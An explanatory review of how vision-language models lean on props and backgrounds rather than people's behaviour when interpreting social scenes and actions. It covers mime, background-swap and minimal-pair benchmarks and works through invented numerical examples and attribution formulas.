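# Reliance of vision-language models on spurious visual cues in social scene understanding

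## What makes a visual cue spurious in a social scene?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes images or video together with text and produces either text or a score for how well a picture and a sentence match. People use these models to caption photographs, search video archives and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. When a picture shows people, the questions are often social, such as whether two men are arguing, whether a child is upset or who is in charge. A model can answer such questions correctly for a poor reason. Cakes appear at most birthday parties, so a model that has learned to connect cake with celebration will recognise most of them, but it will misread a party where the guests are arguing. Researchers call a feature like the cake a spurious cue. A cake is still real evidence of a party, and a model can fail on the same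 picture for other reasons, so the term needs to be used carefully.

### From pixels to an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, short pieces such as words or parts of words, each represented by a vector (a list of numbers). Images must be converted into vectors of the same kind. Most VLMs do this with three components. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical set: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model.

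The encoder works on small squares of the image called patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, for example, use images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. The encoder computes a vector for each patch and mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of skin can reflect the face around it. The connecting network converts these vectors to the format that the language model uses for words. The patch vectors then go into the input alongside the vectors for the question, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the Qwen2.5-VL models. From this input, the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it builds its answer one token at a time. Models that produce a matching score skip this last stage and instead turn the picture into one vector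 and the sentence into another, then measure how similar the two are.

Vision-language models can lose visual detail before the language model processes the image. Google's Gemma 3 models divide an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then average these down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token represents a square 56 pixels wide, which may contain the whole face of someone at the back of a group. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) suggest in *TopoPerception* that training encoders to match pictures to captions, a common method, may also discard visual information that is hard to put into words. If so, encoders should preserve information about a cake, which captions name, better than the angle of someone's shoulders. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, did no better than chance on their test,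 but it used abstract synthetic patterns with no people in them, so it cannot settle whether this is true.

Some models have no separate visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling among recent large systems that pass image patches directly to the language model. When Brown and colleagues trained both designs on the same data with equal compute, the models without an encoder did worse on questions about images.

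### What a social question asks for

*The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception* (Munin, Abassi and colleagues, 2025) defines a social interaction as one person doing something in order to change another person's state. Understanding a social scene therefore means working out who is doing what to whom, and with what feeling and intention. A list of the people and objects in the picture doesn't provide this information. *Incidental visual processing of spatiotemporal cues in communicative interactions* contrasts people lifting a heavy object together with a person who lifts a box while someone nearby drinks from a water bottle. The two scenes contain similar people and objects, but the people interact only in the first. Similarly, an outstretched hand may be the only visible difference between someone begging and someone resting on the same pavement.

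Social cues are the visible features of people that carry this meaning: actions, facial expressions, gaze, posture, and the distance between people. Liu and Enns (2024), in *An action-observation method for studying social perception*, name most of these as cues people use to infer each other's mental states, intentions and likely next actions. *GRASP* (2026) stresses that in a video of several people, a model must match each glance and gesture to the participant who made it, and keep doing so over time. It isn't always clear what counts as a social cue, and *Mapping social relevance in affective scenes* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of social information in complex scenes.

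Models are much better at identifying what is visible in a social scene than at inferring the emotions, intentions and relationships of the people in it. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on 5,455 questions about short videos of people interacting. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered 85% of the questions about visible elements, but only 54% of those about emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships. On the 200 questions that models most often got wrong, the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 39%, compared with 74.4% for people, though choosing questions that are hard for models exaggerates the gap. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with photographs of everyday places. Eighteen models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet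 4.5, came close to people's descriptions of what a place was and what it contained, but fell short on what a person could do there.

### Props, spurious cues and shortcuts

A prop is an object that often accompanies a social situation but does not define it, such as a cake at a celebration. Using a prop is not in itself a mistake, since people use context too. *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions* cites evidence that context changes how people process what they see, probably including actions. *VIBE* (2025) notes that even a face can convey a different emotion when the person's posture changes. If a photograph shows six people from behind, gathered around a lit cake, it is reasonable to guess that they are celebrating a birthday.

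A visual cue is spurious only relative to a particular question and a set of images in which the cue doesn't reliably indicate the right answer. A cake is excellent evidence that there is something to eat, but it is a spurious cue for whether people are celebrating if the images include quarrels over cake and parties without one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects cues that it describes as "not necessarily irrelevant" but unreliable. For example, ski poles lead a model to report skiing when the person is walking, and an umbrella leads it to report rain under a sunny sky. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as the usual spurious cues, because their link with the right answer tends to change between datasets.

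Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on that definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not something a person would use, or did harm. Whether a correlation counts as spurious therefore depends partly on what the developer wanted the model to do.

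Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a sharper way to sort cues, which they developed for text. Write Y for the right answer and X for the feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if one changed the feature:

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into an example without it would produce that answer:

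PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

A cake is rarely necessary or sufficient for a scene to be a celebration. A cheering crowd is still celebrating without one, and a quarrel is still a quarrel if there is a cake in the room. When the behaviour is clear, adding or removing the cake should not change a model's answer. A raised arm, by contrast, may be necessary for a picture to show one person about to strike another, but it is not sufficient, because many people raise an arm to wave. A good model has to use the arm, and is wrong to do so only if it uses nothing else.

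A feature can score low on both and still predict the answer well. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. Swapping the dish named in a review would not change the verdict, but the word predicts it until the model is applied to reviewers with other tastes.

A rule that a model learns from such a cue is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when location no longer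 predicted the shape. It had learned to classify by location rather than shape, and both rules fit the training pictures equally well.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a model "Are these people celebrating?" about four kinds of picture. Cheering settles the answer as yes and quarrelling settles it as no, with or without a cake on the table. The model answers yes this often:

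| | Cake | No cake |
|---|---|---|
| Cheering | 95% | 45% |
| Quarrelling | 75% | 5% |

Comparing across each row shows the effect of the cake, because the behaviour stays fixed. The cake adds 95 − 45 = 50 points among cheering people and 75 − 5 = 70 among quarrelling people, an average of 60. Comparing down each column shows the effect of the behaviour, because the cake stays fixed. Cheering rather than quarrelling adds 95 − 75 = 20 points with a cake and 45 − 5 = 40 without, an average of 30. The model does respond to what the people are doing, but the cake changes its answer twice as much, although only the behaviour is relevant to the correct answer.

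An ordinary test would barely reveal that a model relies on cake to recognise a celebration. Suppose the test has 1,000 photographs in which, as in life, cake and cheering usually go together: 480 of cheering with cake, 480 of quarrels without cake, 20 of cheering without cake, and 20 of quarrels with cake. The model gets 95% of the typical pictures right (912 of 960), but only 9 of the 20 celebrations without cake and 5 of the 20 quarrels with cake. Its overall score is 926, or 92.6%, which a model that judged by behaviour alone and made occasional mistakes could also get. Its accuracy on the 40 atypical pictures is 35%, and on a test with equal numbers of all four kinds it would be 65%.

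Real models show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues collected 124 questions, not all about people, whose pictures contain a misleading cue, and tested 15 models on them, most from 2024 and early 2025. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources but between 15% and 38% on the misleading ones, where random guessing would give 41%. Part of this gap comes from the selection, because they started with questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and GPT-4o's score of 15% is near the bottom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection, still fell from 79% to 27%.

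### Missed, wrong and misread cues

A model can misjudge a social scene by missing the expression or gesture that determines the answer, or by relying on a wrong cue, one that merely tends to accompany the answer. It can also misread a cue, for example by interpreting open mouths and raised arms as rage when they express joy. Kong and colleagues found all three kinds of error. Their models overlooked details of age or role that would have settled a relationship, inferred teacher and pupil from a classroom regardless of how the people were behaving, and labelled two friends in the shirts of different teams as teammates, although different shirts normally mark opponents.

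These failures can occur together, since a model that has missed the quarrel may have little evidence except the cake. If the behaviour has only a small effect on the answer, the model may have missed it or misread it, and the four percentages above do not distinguish between the two. Asking the model what the people are doing with their arms and faces would help. *VIBE* builds this check into its method by examining the cues a model names separately from the inferences it draws from them.

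A model can also answer from the question's wording, which is a separate problem because it involves no visual cue. Anyone can guess why a woman is comforting a crying boy if the options are that he has hurt himself and that he has won a prize. A tester can check for this by withholding the picture. In the invented example, a model that used only the wording would answer yes equally often in all four cells, say 55% of the time, so the effects of cake and behaviour would both be zero.

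Zhou and colleagues classify the shortcuts in a benchmark as statistical or semantic. A statistical shortcut depends on regularities in the data. For example, a model may infer one thing from another because the two often appear together, or answer from the text alone because certain wordings regularly accompany certain images. A semantic shortcut is visible in a single item, because the meaning of the input provides another way to reach the answer. The question about the crying boy is one example. Another is a vague question such as "What is the category of this image?", which a model can answer by shape when the tester meant to examine texture. Semantic shortcuts also produce statistical patterns, so Zhou and colleagues treat them as a subset of statistical shortcuts.

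They also hold that VLM benchmarks are vulnerable mainly to semantic shortcuts, because testers usually do not train the model on the task first. This fits poorly with the results of Yang and colleagues, who did not train their 15 models on the task either but still found that objects that commonly occur together accounted for a third of the 124 cases. The models had presumably learned this pattern during their original training.

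### Observing and intervening

Attention maps, which show how strongly a model's attention weights point to each image region, and the model's stated reasons can establish which cues deserve suspicion, but not that the answer depended on them. Removing, swapping or masking an element of the input can establish that the answer depends on that element in the images tested, provided the edit changed nothing else that matters. Bell and Wang recount a case in which heatmaps of a model for detecting pneumonia highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient before an X-ray. Showing that the diagnosis depended on the token would require removing it and checking whether the diagnosis changed. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use the term "stress test" for this kind of check, which changes something that should not matter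 to see whether the prediction changes.

Such tests are simplest for cues like the cake, which can be removed without changing the right answer. Removing a cue like the raised arm may change the right answer, so the tester has to keep the arm and alter the rest of the scene, which adds new features that may themselves cause errors. Joshi and colleagues had this problem with text when they tested RoBERTa-large, a language model, on two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the paired sentences shared most of their words, but the first did not imply the second. Both sets should have revealed whether the model treated shared words as proof of implication. It scored 56% on one and 94% on the other, but the harder set also contained constructions that were rare in its training data. Similarly, an editor who turns cheering guests into quarrelling ones has to redraw faces, arms and distances all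 at once, so the tester may attribute an error to the cake when an unfamiliar grimace caused it.

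## Can models recognise an action without its usual objects and setting?

Mime can test whether a model reads people's behaviour, because it keeps the behaviour and removes the usual objects and setting without any editing. Someone miming a basketball shot moves much as a player would, but without a ball, hoop or court, and people watching still recognise the shot. A model that identifies basketball by the ball and the court should fail to recognise the mime. Most of the actions in these experiments are sports, chores and music-making, so the results bear on social scenes only indirectly, by showing how much a model can recognise from body movement alone.

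### The MIME experiment

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MIME, built from motion capture, which records the positions of markers on an actor's body. Two actors, one of them a professional, mimed actions such as swimming, playing the violin and lifting weights, with three takes of each. The researchers left out gestures like waving because these involve no object or setting to remove. They kept a recording only if at least two of three authors gave it the same label without seeing the action's name. That left 86 recordings of 47 kinds of action.

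The researchers used software to transfer the movements to 3D characters and rendered each recording in ten ways. Four versions show a man in casual clothes on a blank background, each from a different angle. A fifth replaces him with a woman and a sixth with a figure in a spacesuit. The remaining four place the man or the spacesuited figure in front of a photograph that either fits the action, such as a basketball court for a basketball shot, or misleads, such as a living room. This produced 860 videos, in which versions of the same movement differ in angle, character or background.

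Models and people answered two kinds of question about each video. The multiple-choice version had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Cho and colleagues drew the wrong options at random after removing the ten action names closest in meaning to the right one, which made the wrong options easier to rule out. The other version asked for a short phrase, which a program accepted if it was similar enough in meaning to the correct label. The program made some mistakes, such as accepting a baseball swing for a baseball pitch, but the researchers judged them too few to matter much. The human answers came from 60 people from a university engineering school, with three answering for each video.

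The six models were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers given by three of these models and by people when the man wore casual clothes and was seen from the front.

| | Blank background | Fitting background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, multiple choice | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, free answer | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
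| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, multiple choice | 39.5 | 68.6 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, free answer | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| Phi 3.5, multiple choice | 29.1 | 73.3 | 31.4 |
| Phi 3.5, free answer | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8.1 |
| People, multiple choice | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| People, free answer | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |

Each model score is based on 86 videos (Gemini's three multiple-choice scores correspond to 45, 59 and 32 right answers), so differences of a few points between models mean little. Still, all six models did better on multiple choice with a fitting background, and all but Phi did worse with a misleading one. The wrong options were chosen at random, so they would seldom have included an action that suited the misleading background. The fall in multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much the background misled the models.

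As a control, the researchers collected REAL, a set of 47 ordinary stock videos, one for each kind of action, with the props, clothes and settings in place. The models answered nearly all of its multiple-choice questions correctly and did only slightly worse on free-form answers, so they could evidently recognise actions such as a deadlift and handle the question format. Comparing REAL with MIME cannot show that the props made the difference, because REAL also differs in using real footage, which the models may have seen in training. Erasing the objects and backgrounds from REAL would have given a much better comparison, but Cho and colleagues tried this and could not get consistent results.

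### What does a fitting background prove?

Anyone could guess the action from a basketball court, so the improvement with a fitting background does not indicate a problem. Measuring how much of Gemini's 68.6% came from the gesture would require showing it the court without the player and asking the same question. Cho and colleagues report no such control.

Phi 3.5's results give a rough idea of how much the background alone can contribute. The model scored 29.1% with a blank background, barely above guessing, but 73.3% with a background that suited the gesture, the highest of the six models. The simplest explanation is that the background supplied nearly all of its right answers. If so, a model could match Gemini's 68.6% without reading the gesture at all. However, Phi scored 44.2% when the figure on the blank background wore a spacesuit, so it may be able to read more of the movement than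 the 29.1% suggests.

*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a background-only test, using other models. Its UNSCENE benchmark includes 601 videos of places with nobody in them. Each video has two yes-or-no questions, one of which asks about an action that is typical of the place but not happening. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Five existing video models scored between 7% and 34%, and an empty snow-covered mountain could lead a model to report someone skiing. A low score does not always mean that the scene misled the model, because a model that answers yes to every question would score zero whatever the video showed. The models tested were also early systems, such as Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat2. The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this kind of error "scene-event fabrication", and uses "object-action fabrication"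 when an object leads a model to report an action that is not shown.

Within MIME, the misleading background is better evidence of a fault than the fitting one, because it led the models to miss answers they had been getting right. Gemini's correct free answers fell from 17 to 11, and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B's from 5 to 1. These numbers are small, but people shown the same videos did slightly better with the misleading background than without it. The prompt for free answers also warned that relevant objects and backgrounds might be absent and told the model to think only about the action, which weakens the defence that an uncertain observer should give some weight to the surroundings.

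### Are the rendered figures themselves the problem?

The models' training data probably contained far more footage of real people than of animated characters. Cho and colleagues accept that this may have lowered the scores, but reply that people still recognise the actions. That shows the videos contain enough information, but unfamiliar rendering could still prevent models from using it. Rendering alone cannot explain why scores differ between backgrounds, since the same figure appears in front of all of them. It could contribute indirectly, because a model may rely more on the background when the figure is hard to interpret.

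Videos of real people miming offer a rough check on whether MIME's rendering lowers scores. Mimetics is a 2021 collection of 713 YouTube clips of people miming actions or doing them in unusual places, such as surfing indoors. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested two sizes of InternVL3 on it, with five options per question. The model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 62.8%, and the one with 78 billion scored 66.6%. The older InternVL2.5 8B scored only 31.4% on MIME with a blank background, although having four options made guessing easier. The comparison is loose because the models differ, some Mimetics clips contain helpful context, and the clips may have been in the training data. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the rendering accounts for part of the low scores on MIME.

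There appear to be no published MIME scores for newer models. The closest test uses point-light displays, which show a moving body only as dots at its joints, without objects, clothes or background. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) used motion capture to make 158 displays of one person and 70 of people interacting. For the single figures, models chose the action's name from three options, so guessing would give 33.3%. GPT-5 scored 40.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 41.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.1%. On the interactions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 41% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 25.7%. People scored above 93% on both sets, though only two took part.

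These scores make it less likely that the problem disappeared with the models of 2024, but the test gave the models very little visual information. Each received eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels from the middle of the clip, which at 30 frames a second would cover about a quarter of a second. That may be too short for even a person to tell sweeping from mopping. White dots also resemble ordinary footage even less than a rendered man does. A fairer update of MIME would test current models on the full-length original videos and on the backgrounds alone.

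### Failing to see the gesture and failing to interpret it

Cho and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe what it saw before giving a free-form answer, then classified the descriptions by hand to separate errors of observation from errors of interpretation. On the blank background, the model described the gesture incorrectly in about 80% of its failures. In another 15%, it described the gesture correctly but misinterpreted it. For example, it accurately described the wind-up and release of a baseball pitch but concluded that the person was bowling. In the few remaining cases, its answer was a reasonable alternative.

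About three-quarters of the descriptions in that 80% were partly right. When the action was driving, for example, Gemini correctly described small, controlled hand movements, but misinterpreted them as operating something like a remote control and answered "riding a tiny board". Only about a fifth of all failures involved descriptions that were entirely wrong. So the model often recognised part of a movement, but not enough to identify the action.

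The background affected the descriptions as well as the answers. The researchers attributed 24% of all Gemini's predictions with misleading backgrounds to confusion caused by the setting. When the figure mimed climbing in front of a concert hall, Gemini described sweeping, rhythmic arm movements and concluded that he was conducting an orchestra. This error probably came from reliance on the wrong cue, although it looks like a failure to see the gesture. The percentages are best treated as approximate, because a model's description may not accurately reflect what its visual system registered.

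Asking for such descriptions did little to improve accuracy. Step-by-step prompting raised Gemini's multiple-choice score on the blank background from 52.3% to 54.7% and its free-answer score from 19.8% to 22.1%, a gain of two videos in each case. InternVL2.5 got worse on both. Adding three solved examples to the prompt had a much larger effect on one model, raising GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice score from 41.9% to 74.4%. Its first score had therefore understated how much it could extract from the videos. But its free answers became slightly worse, so the examples helped it choose between options but not name the action on its own.

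The examples did not make GPT-4o Mini less dependent on the setting either. Its multiple-choice score rose to 94.2% with a fitting background but only to 52.3% with a misleading one, which widened the gap from 29 points to 42. Gemini gained less from the examples, reaching 57.0% on the blank background, and its free-form answers also got worse.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) did not help. Cho and colleagues trained the visual encoders of three open models on 36 mimes at a time and tested them on others. Afterwards, all three scored about three points lower on multiple choice, and none answered any open-ended question correctly. The models probably memorised the training videos because there were so few, and Cho and colleagues do not regard the result as evidence against fine-tuning on a larger collection.

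### Static bias in video recognition

In action recognition, static bias means identifying an action from the background or objects instead of the movement. Researchers found it in older classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of actions, long before anyone tested VLMs on mime. One experiment from 2022 used Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips in 400 categories, with the people painted out. Many classifiers trained on these clips reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 0.25% for guessing, according to *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues, 2025).

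That result shows how much of the answer the background contains, but a classifier trained on normal videos might still use the person. Fukuzawa and colleagues therefore trained models on normal videos and hid parts of the picture afterwards. They used ViFi-CLIP and ActionCLIP, two video versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Such a model can recognise an action it has had no labelled examples of by comparing the video with the action's name, which is what "zero-shot" means in the title. Segmentation software outlined the people and objects in each frame, and the researchers painted over one part or another:

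X = (1 − M) ⊙ V + c · M

Here V is the original frame, M is a grid with 1 at every pixel to cover and 0 elsewhere, c is a random colour, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The researchers measured accuracy on the intact video, then with everything but the person covered (P-top1, for person), and then with a coloured box over the person (B-top1, for background).

On Kinetics categories absent from its training examples, ViFi-CLIP scored 51.6% on intact videos. It kept about three-quarters of that accuracy (38.6%) when the person was hidden, but scored only 6.9% when only the person was visible. ActionCLIP's scores were lower but showed the same pattern.

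The 6.9% accuracy partly reflects the model's unfamiliarity with masked images, since ordinary training data contains nothing like a person surrounded by flat purple. When the researchers covered the background in half of the training videos, accuracy on the person alone doubled to 14.0%, while accuracy on intact videos fell by less than a percentage point. But accuracy on the background alone was still 38.4%, so this training had hardly reduced what the model could do without the person.

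The masks also helped when the setting did not indicate the action. In another experiment, Fukuzawa and colleagues trained on 350 Kinetics categories and tested on the 50 Mimetics categories, none of which were used in training. ViFi-CLIP's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 19.3% when masks covered the background in two-thirds of the training videos. On the corresponding 50 Kinetics categories, where the usual settings were present, its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.4%.

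Objects are harder to dismiss as a distraction, because their movement may define the action. Putting a cup on a table differs from pretending to do so only in where the cup ends up. Something-Something v2, another video collection, has plain backgrounds and categories such as "tearing something into two pieces", but paper appears in few other categories, so a model can guess tearing whenever it sees paper. When rectangles covered the objects in half of the training videos, ViFi-CLIP's accuracy on the categories it had trained on fell from 12.9% to 11.8%. Painting the objects and the background in two different colours, which hides what the objects are but leaves their outlines and movement visible, instead raised accuracy from 12.9% to 13.9%. ActionCLIP gained more from the painting, rising from 8.7% to 11.3%. On new categories, the painting improved ActionCLIP but made ViFi-CLIP slightly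 worse.

### People in the wrong setting

Masking takes information away. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* instead puts the person and the background in conflict and compares three families of model. Its test videos come from HAT Action Swap, which pastes a person doing one action onto the background of another, for instance someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The authors report two numbers:

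SHAcc = share of videos for which the model names the person's action

SBErr = share of videos for which the model names the background's action

The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give an answer that fits neither. InternVL3 had to choose between the person's action, the background's action and three random ones, so guessing would give 20% on each measure. The authors scored the other models on the same five choices:

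| | Person's action (SHAcc) | Background's action (SBErr) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| SigLIP2 (similar to CLIP) | 25.5 | 58.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3 78B | 45.7 | 48.4 |

All five models chose the background's action more often than the person's. The larger InternVL3 came closest to an even split. Those two actions made up 94% of its answers, so it rarely picked an unrelated one, which would be odd if it had failed to see the person. It may have recognised both actions in many videos without firmly preferring the one the person was doing. The totals also cannot rule out that it followed the person in clips where the movement was clear and the background in the rest.

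The effect depends on how closely a setting is tied to one action. With all 400 Kinetics categories to choose from, CLIP gave the background's action for 89% of the videos set in a weather studio, but for none of those with a background taken from clarinet playing, which can happen almost anywhere. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each video, so they had no information about movement. When Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky gave InternVL3 more frames, more of its answers matched the person's action and fewer matched the background's. Using a larger model increased the answers that matched the person's action but did not reduce those that matched the background's. However, cut-out people placed on different backgrounds look artificial, and the main results include no human scores for comparison.

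### Reducing background bias

The most direct remedy is to remove the background from the video before the model processes it. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky tried this with Slow-Only, retrained on 50 Kinetics categories. Errors that followed the background fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy on ordinary videos also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%, because much of the removed background was useful context. A version that received both the full video and the cut-out person, and learned how much weight to give each, raised accuracy on ordinary videos to 52.0%, but reduced background errors only to 19.6%.

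Adding training videos that placed people on unrelated backgrounds cut the original classifier's background errors to 14.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary videos by about three points. The added videos were made in much the same way as the test videos, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with cut-out figures. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy also rose from 6.9% to 10.2% on Mimetics, which is real footage.

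Rebuilding a large VLM is rarely practical, so only the prompt was changed for GPT-4o Mini. Telling it to consider the person and ignore the background reduced background errors by 4.75 points compared with a neutral question, and the opposite instruction increased them. GPT-4.1 then wrote 20 prompts in succession, receiving GPT-4o Mini's results after each one. The best prompt reduced background errors by 9.85 points, although picking the best of 20 somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Since wording alone changed the answers, GPT-4o Mini must have been able to use more information about the person than it did when simply asked what action was being performed.

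## Can models tell apart scenes that look alike but differ in social meaning?

Minimal pairs test whether a model relies on the surroundings by keeping much of the scene and changing what the people are doing, whereas the mime videos keep the behaviour and remove its usual surroundings. *CV-Probes* (Benova, Gregor and Gatt, 2024) gives the example of two photographs that each show a woman sitting in the street with a cup in her hand, where only one of the women is begging. A caption saying that she sits there with a cup fits both photographs, but a caption saying that she begs fits only one. A model that has learned to associate begging with a cup and a pavement will accept "begs" for both.

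### Building the pairs

Researchers had already used similar pairs to test whether models understand verbs. SVO-Probes (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) pairs a caption with two photographs, one that fits it and one that shows a different subject, verb or object. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) used this test on six models that score how well an image matches a text. CLIP gave the right photograph the higher score 82% of the time and the newer Qwen3-VL-Embed 91%, where guessing would give 50%. All six models did worst when the verb differed. The benchmark's wrong photographs were also fairly easy to reject. Accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower when the researchers used wrong photographs that other models had retrieved from the whole collection.

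SVO-Probes is now mainly of historical interest because many of its photographs are no longer online. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that only 8,984 of the 14,097 were still available in May 2025. Many of the dataset's verbs also have little to do with social meaning. For example, telling walking from running requires no knowledge of anyone's intentions.

For CV-Probes, Benova and colleagues chose 27 "socially grounded" verbs, meaning verbs that depend on intentions or social roles, such as "beg", "pray", "guard" and "interrogate". They selected the verbs, and five photographs for each, from imSitu, a collection of photographs sorted by activity. They wrote a caption for every photograph using the social verb, with help from ChatGPT. Volunteers then wrote "physically grounded" captions for the same photographs, describing only what they could see and leaving out the social verb.

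The researchers next used CLIP to search a large web collection for other photographs that matched the plain captions, and checked by hand that the social captions did not apply to them. For a photograph of people praying, for instance, they found one of men standing with crossed arms. The finished set has 117 socially grounded and 171 physically grounded image-caption pairs.

Details such as "in the street" might help a model decide without relying on the verb, so the researchers also cut every caption down to a subject, verb and object. Three native English speakers judged each item with these short captions, and the researchers rewrote the caption if at least two of them disagreed with the intended answer. The human scores came from a second round with 24 people.

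### Accepting true captions and rejecting false ones

The models saw one photograph and one caption at a time and decided whether they matched. The important case is the social caption paired with the photograph that only looks similar, because a model that always answers yes would get every other combination right. The table gives results for the short captions. Its last column shows how often a model accepted the social caption when it was true, minus how often it accepted it when it was false.

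| | True social caption accepted (%) | False social caption rejected (%) | Difference in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 96.6 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 94.0 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| BLIP2 | 47.0 | 91.2 | 38.2 |
| BLIP | 75.2 | 74.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 78.4 | 69.8 |
| People | 98.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 |

FLAVA, a matching model from 2022, did very well on the true captions but also accepted 87.1% of the false ones, so its acceptance of a caption is very weak evidence that the woman is begging. Benova and colleagues suggest that FLAVA may accept a caption whenever the people or the place match. Its training did not include deliberately difficult mismatches, which might have taught it to check more than that.

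The share of false captions a model rejects is no better as a measure on its own. BLIP2 rejected more of them than people did, but it also rejected over half of the true ones. It behaved similarly on SVO-Probes. In a 2026 retrieval study, Beňová and colleagues found that its matching component labeled as "no match" 77% to 87% of the pairs that people had judged correct. The difference in acceptance between true and false captions corrects for a model's tendency to accept or reject most captions. By that measure, BLIP2, which usually rejects captions, scores about the same as LLaVA-NeXT, which usually accepts them.

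In 2024, GPT-4o was almost as good as people at rejecting false social captions. Its score corresponds to 134 correct rejections out of 171, compared with 136 for people. The failures of FLAVA and LLaVA-NeXT are therefore not shared by all VLMs. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o, but no newer scores on this test seem to have been published.

People accepted about a fifth of the social captions that the researchers considered false, so some of the labels are debatable. For example, viewers often cannot rule out from a photograph that a woman sitting with a cup is begging. GPT-4o and people had similar total scores, but they may have made different mistakes. Benova and colleagues compared other models' match probabilities with the human votes and found correlations of at most 0.27, but they could not make this comparison for GPT-4o because its probabilities were not readily available.

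### How much does the verb count?

If a model understands the difference between the two photographs, the word "begs" should push it towards a match for one and away from a match for the other. Benova and colleagues checked this with MM-SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much each word and each part of the image contributed to the output.

MM-SHAP works by hiding parts of the input. It hides some of the words and image patches, records the probability of a match, then reveals one more piece and records the change. The effect of a piece depends on what else is visible, so the method repeats this with different combinations and averages the changes. The average is called a Shapley value, after a formula for dividing the winnings of a team among its members:

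φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(S with j) − p(S) ]

In this formula, j is the piece, n is the number of pieces, p is the model's output, and the sum runs over every set S of the other pieces. The first bracket is each set's weight in the average. With 24 pieces there are more than 16 million combinations, so in practice software tests a sample of them.

In an invented example, the only two pieces are the patch with the cup and the word "begs". The probability of a match is 30% with both hidden, 40% with only the cup visible, 50% with only the word visible, and 80% with both visible. The cup adds 10 percentage points when the word is hidden and 30 when it is visible, so its credit is the average, 20 points. The word adds 20 points without the cup and 40 with it, so its credit is 30 points. Together, these credits account for the rise from 30% to 80%.

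MM-SHAP then adds up the sizes of these values, ignoring plus and minus signs, to find the text's share of the credit:

T-SHAP = Φ(text) / ( Φ(text) + Φ(image) )

In the example, the text's share is 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so *MM-SHAP* (2022), which introduced the method, could apply it even to a version of the model ALBEF that rejected every true caption.

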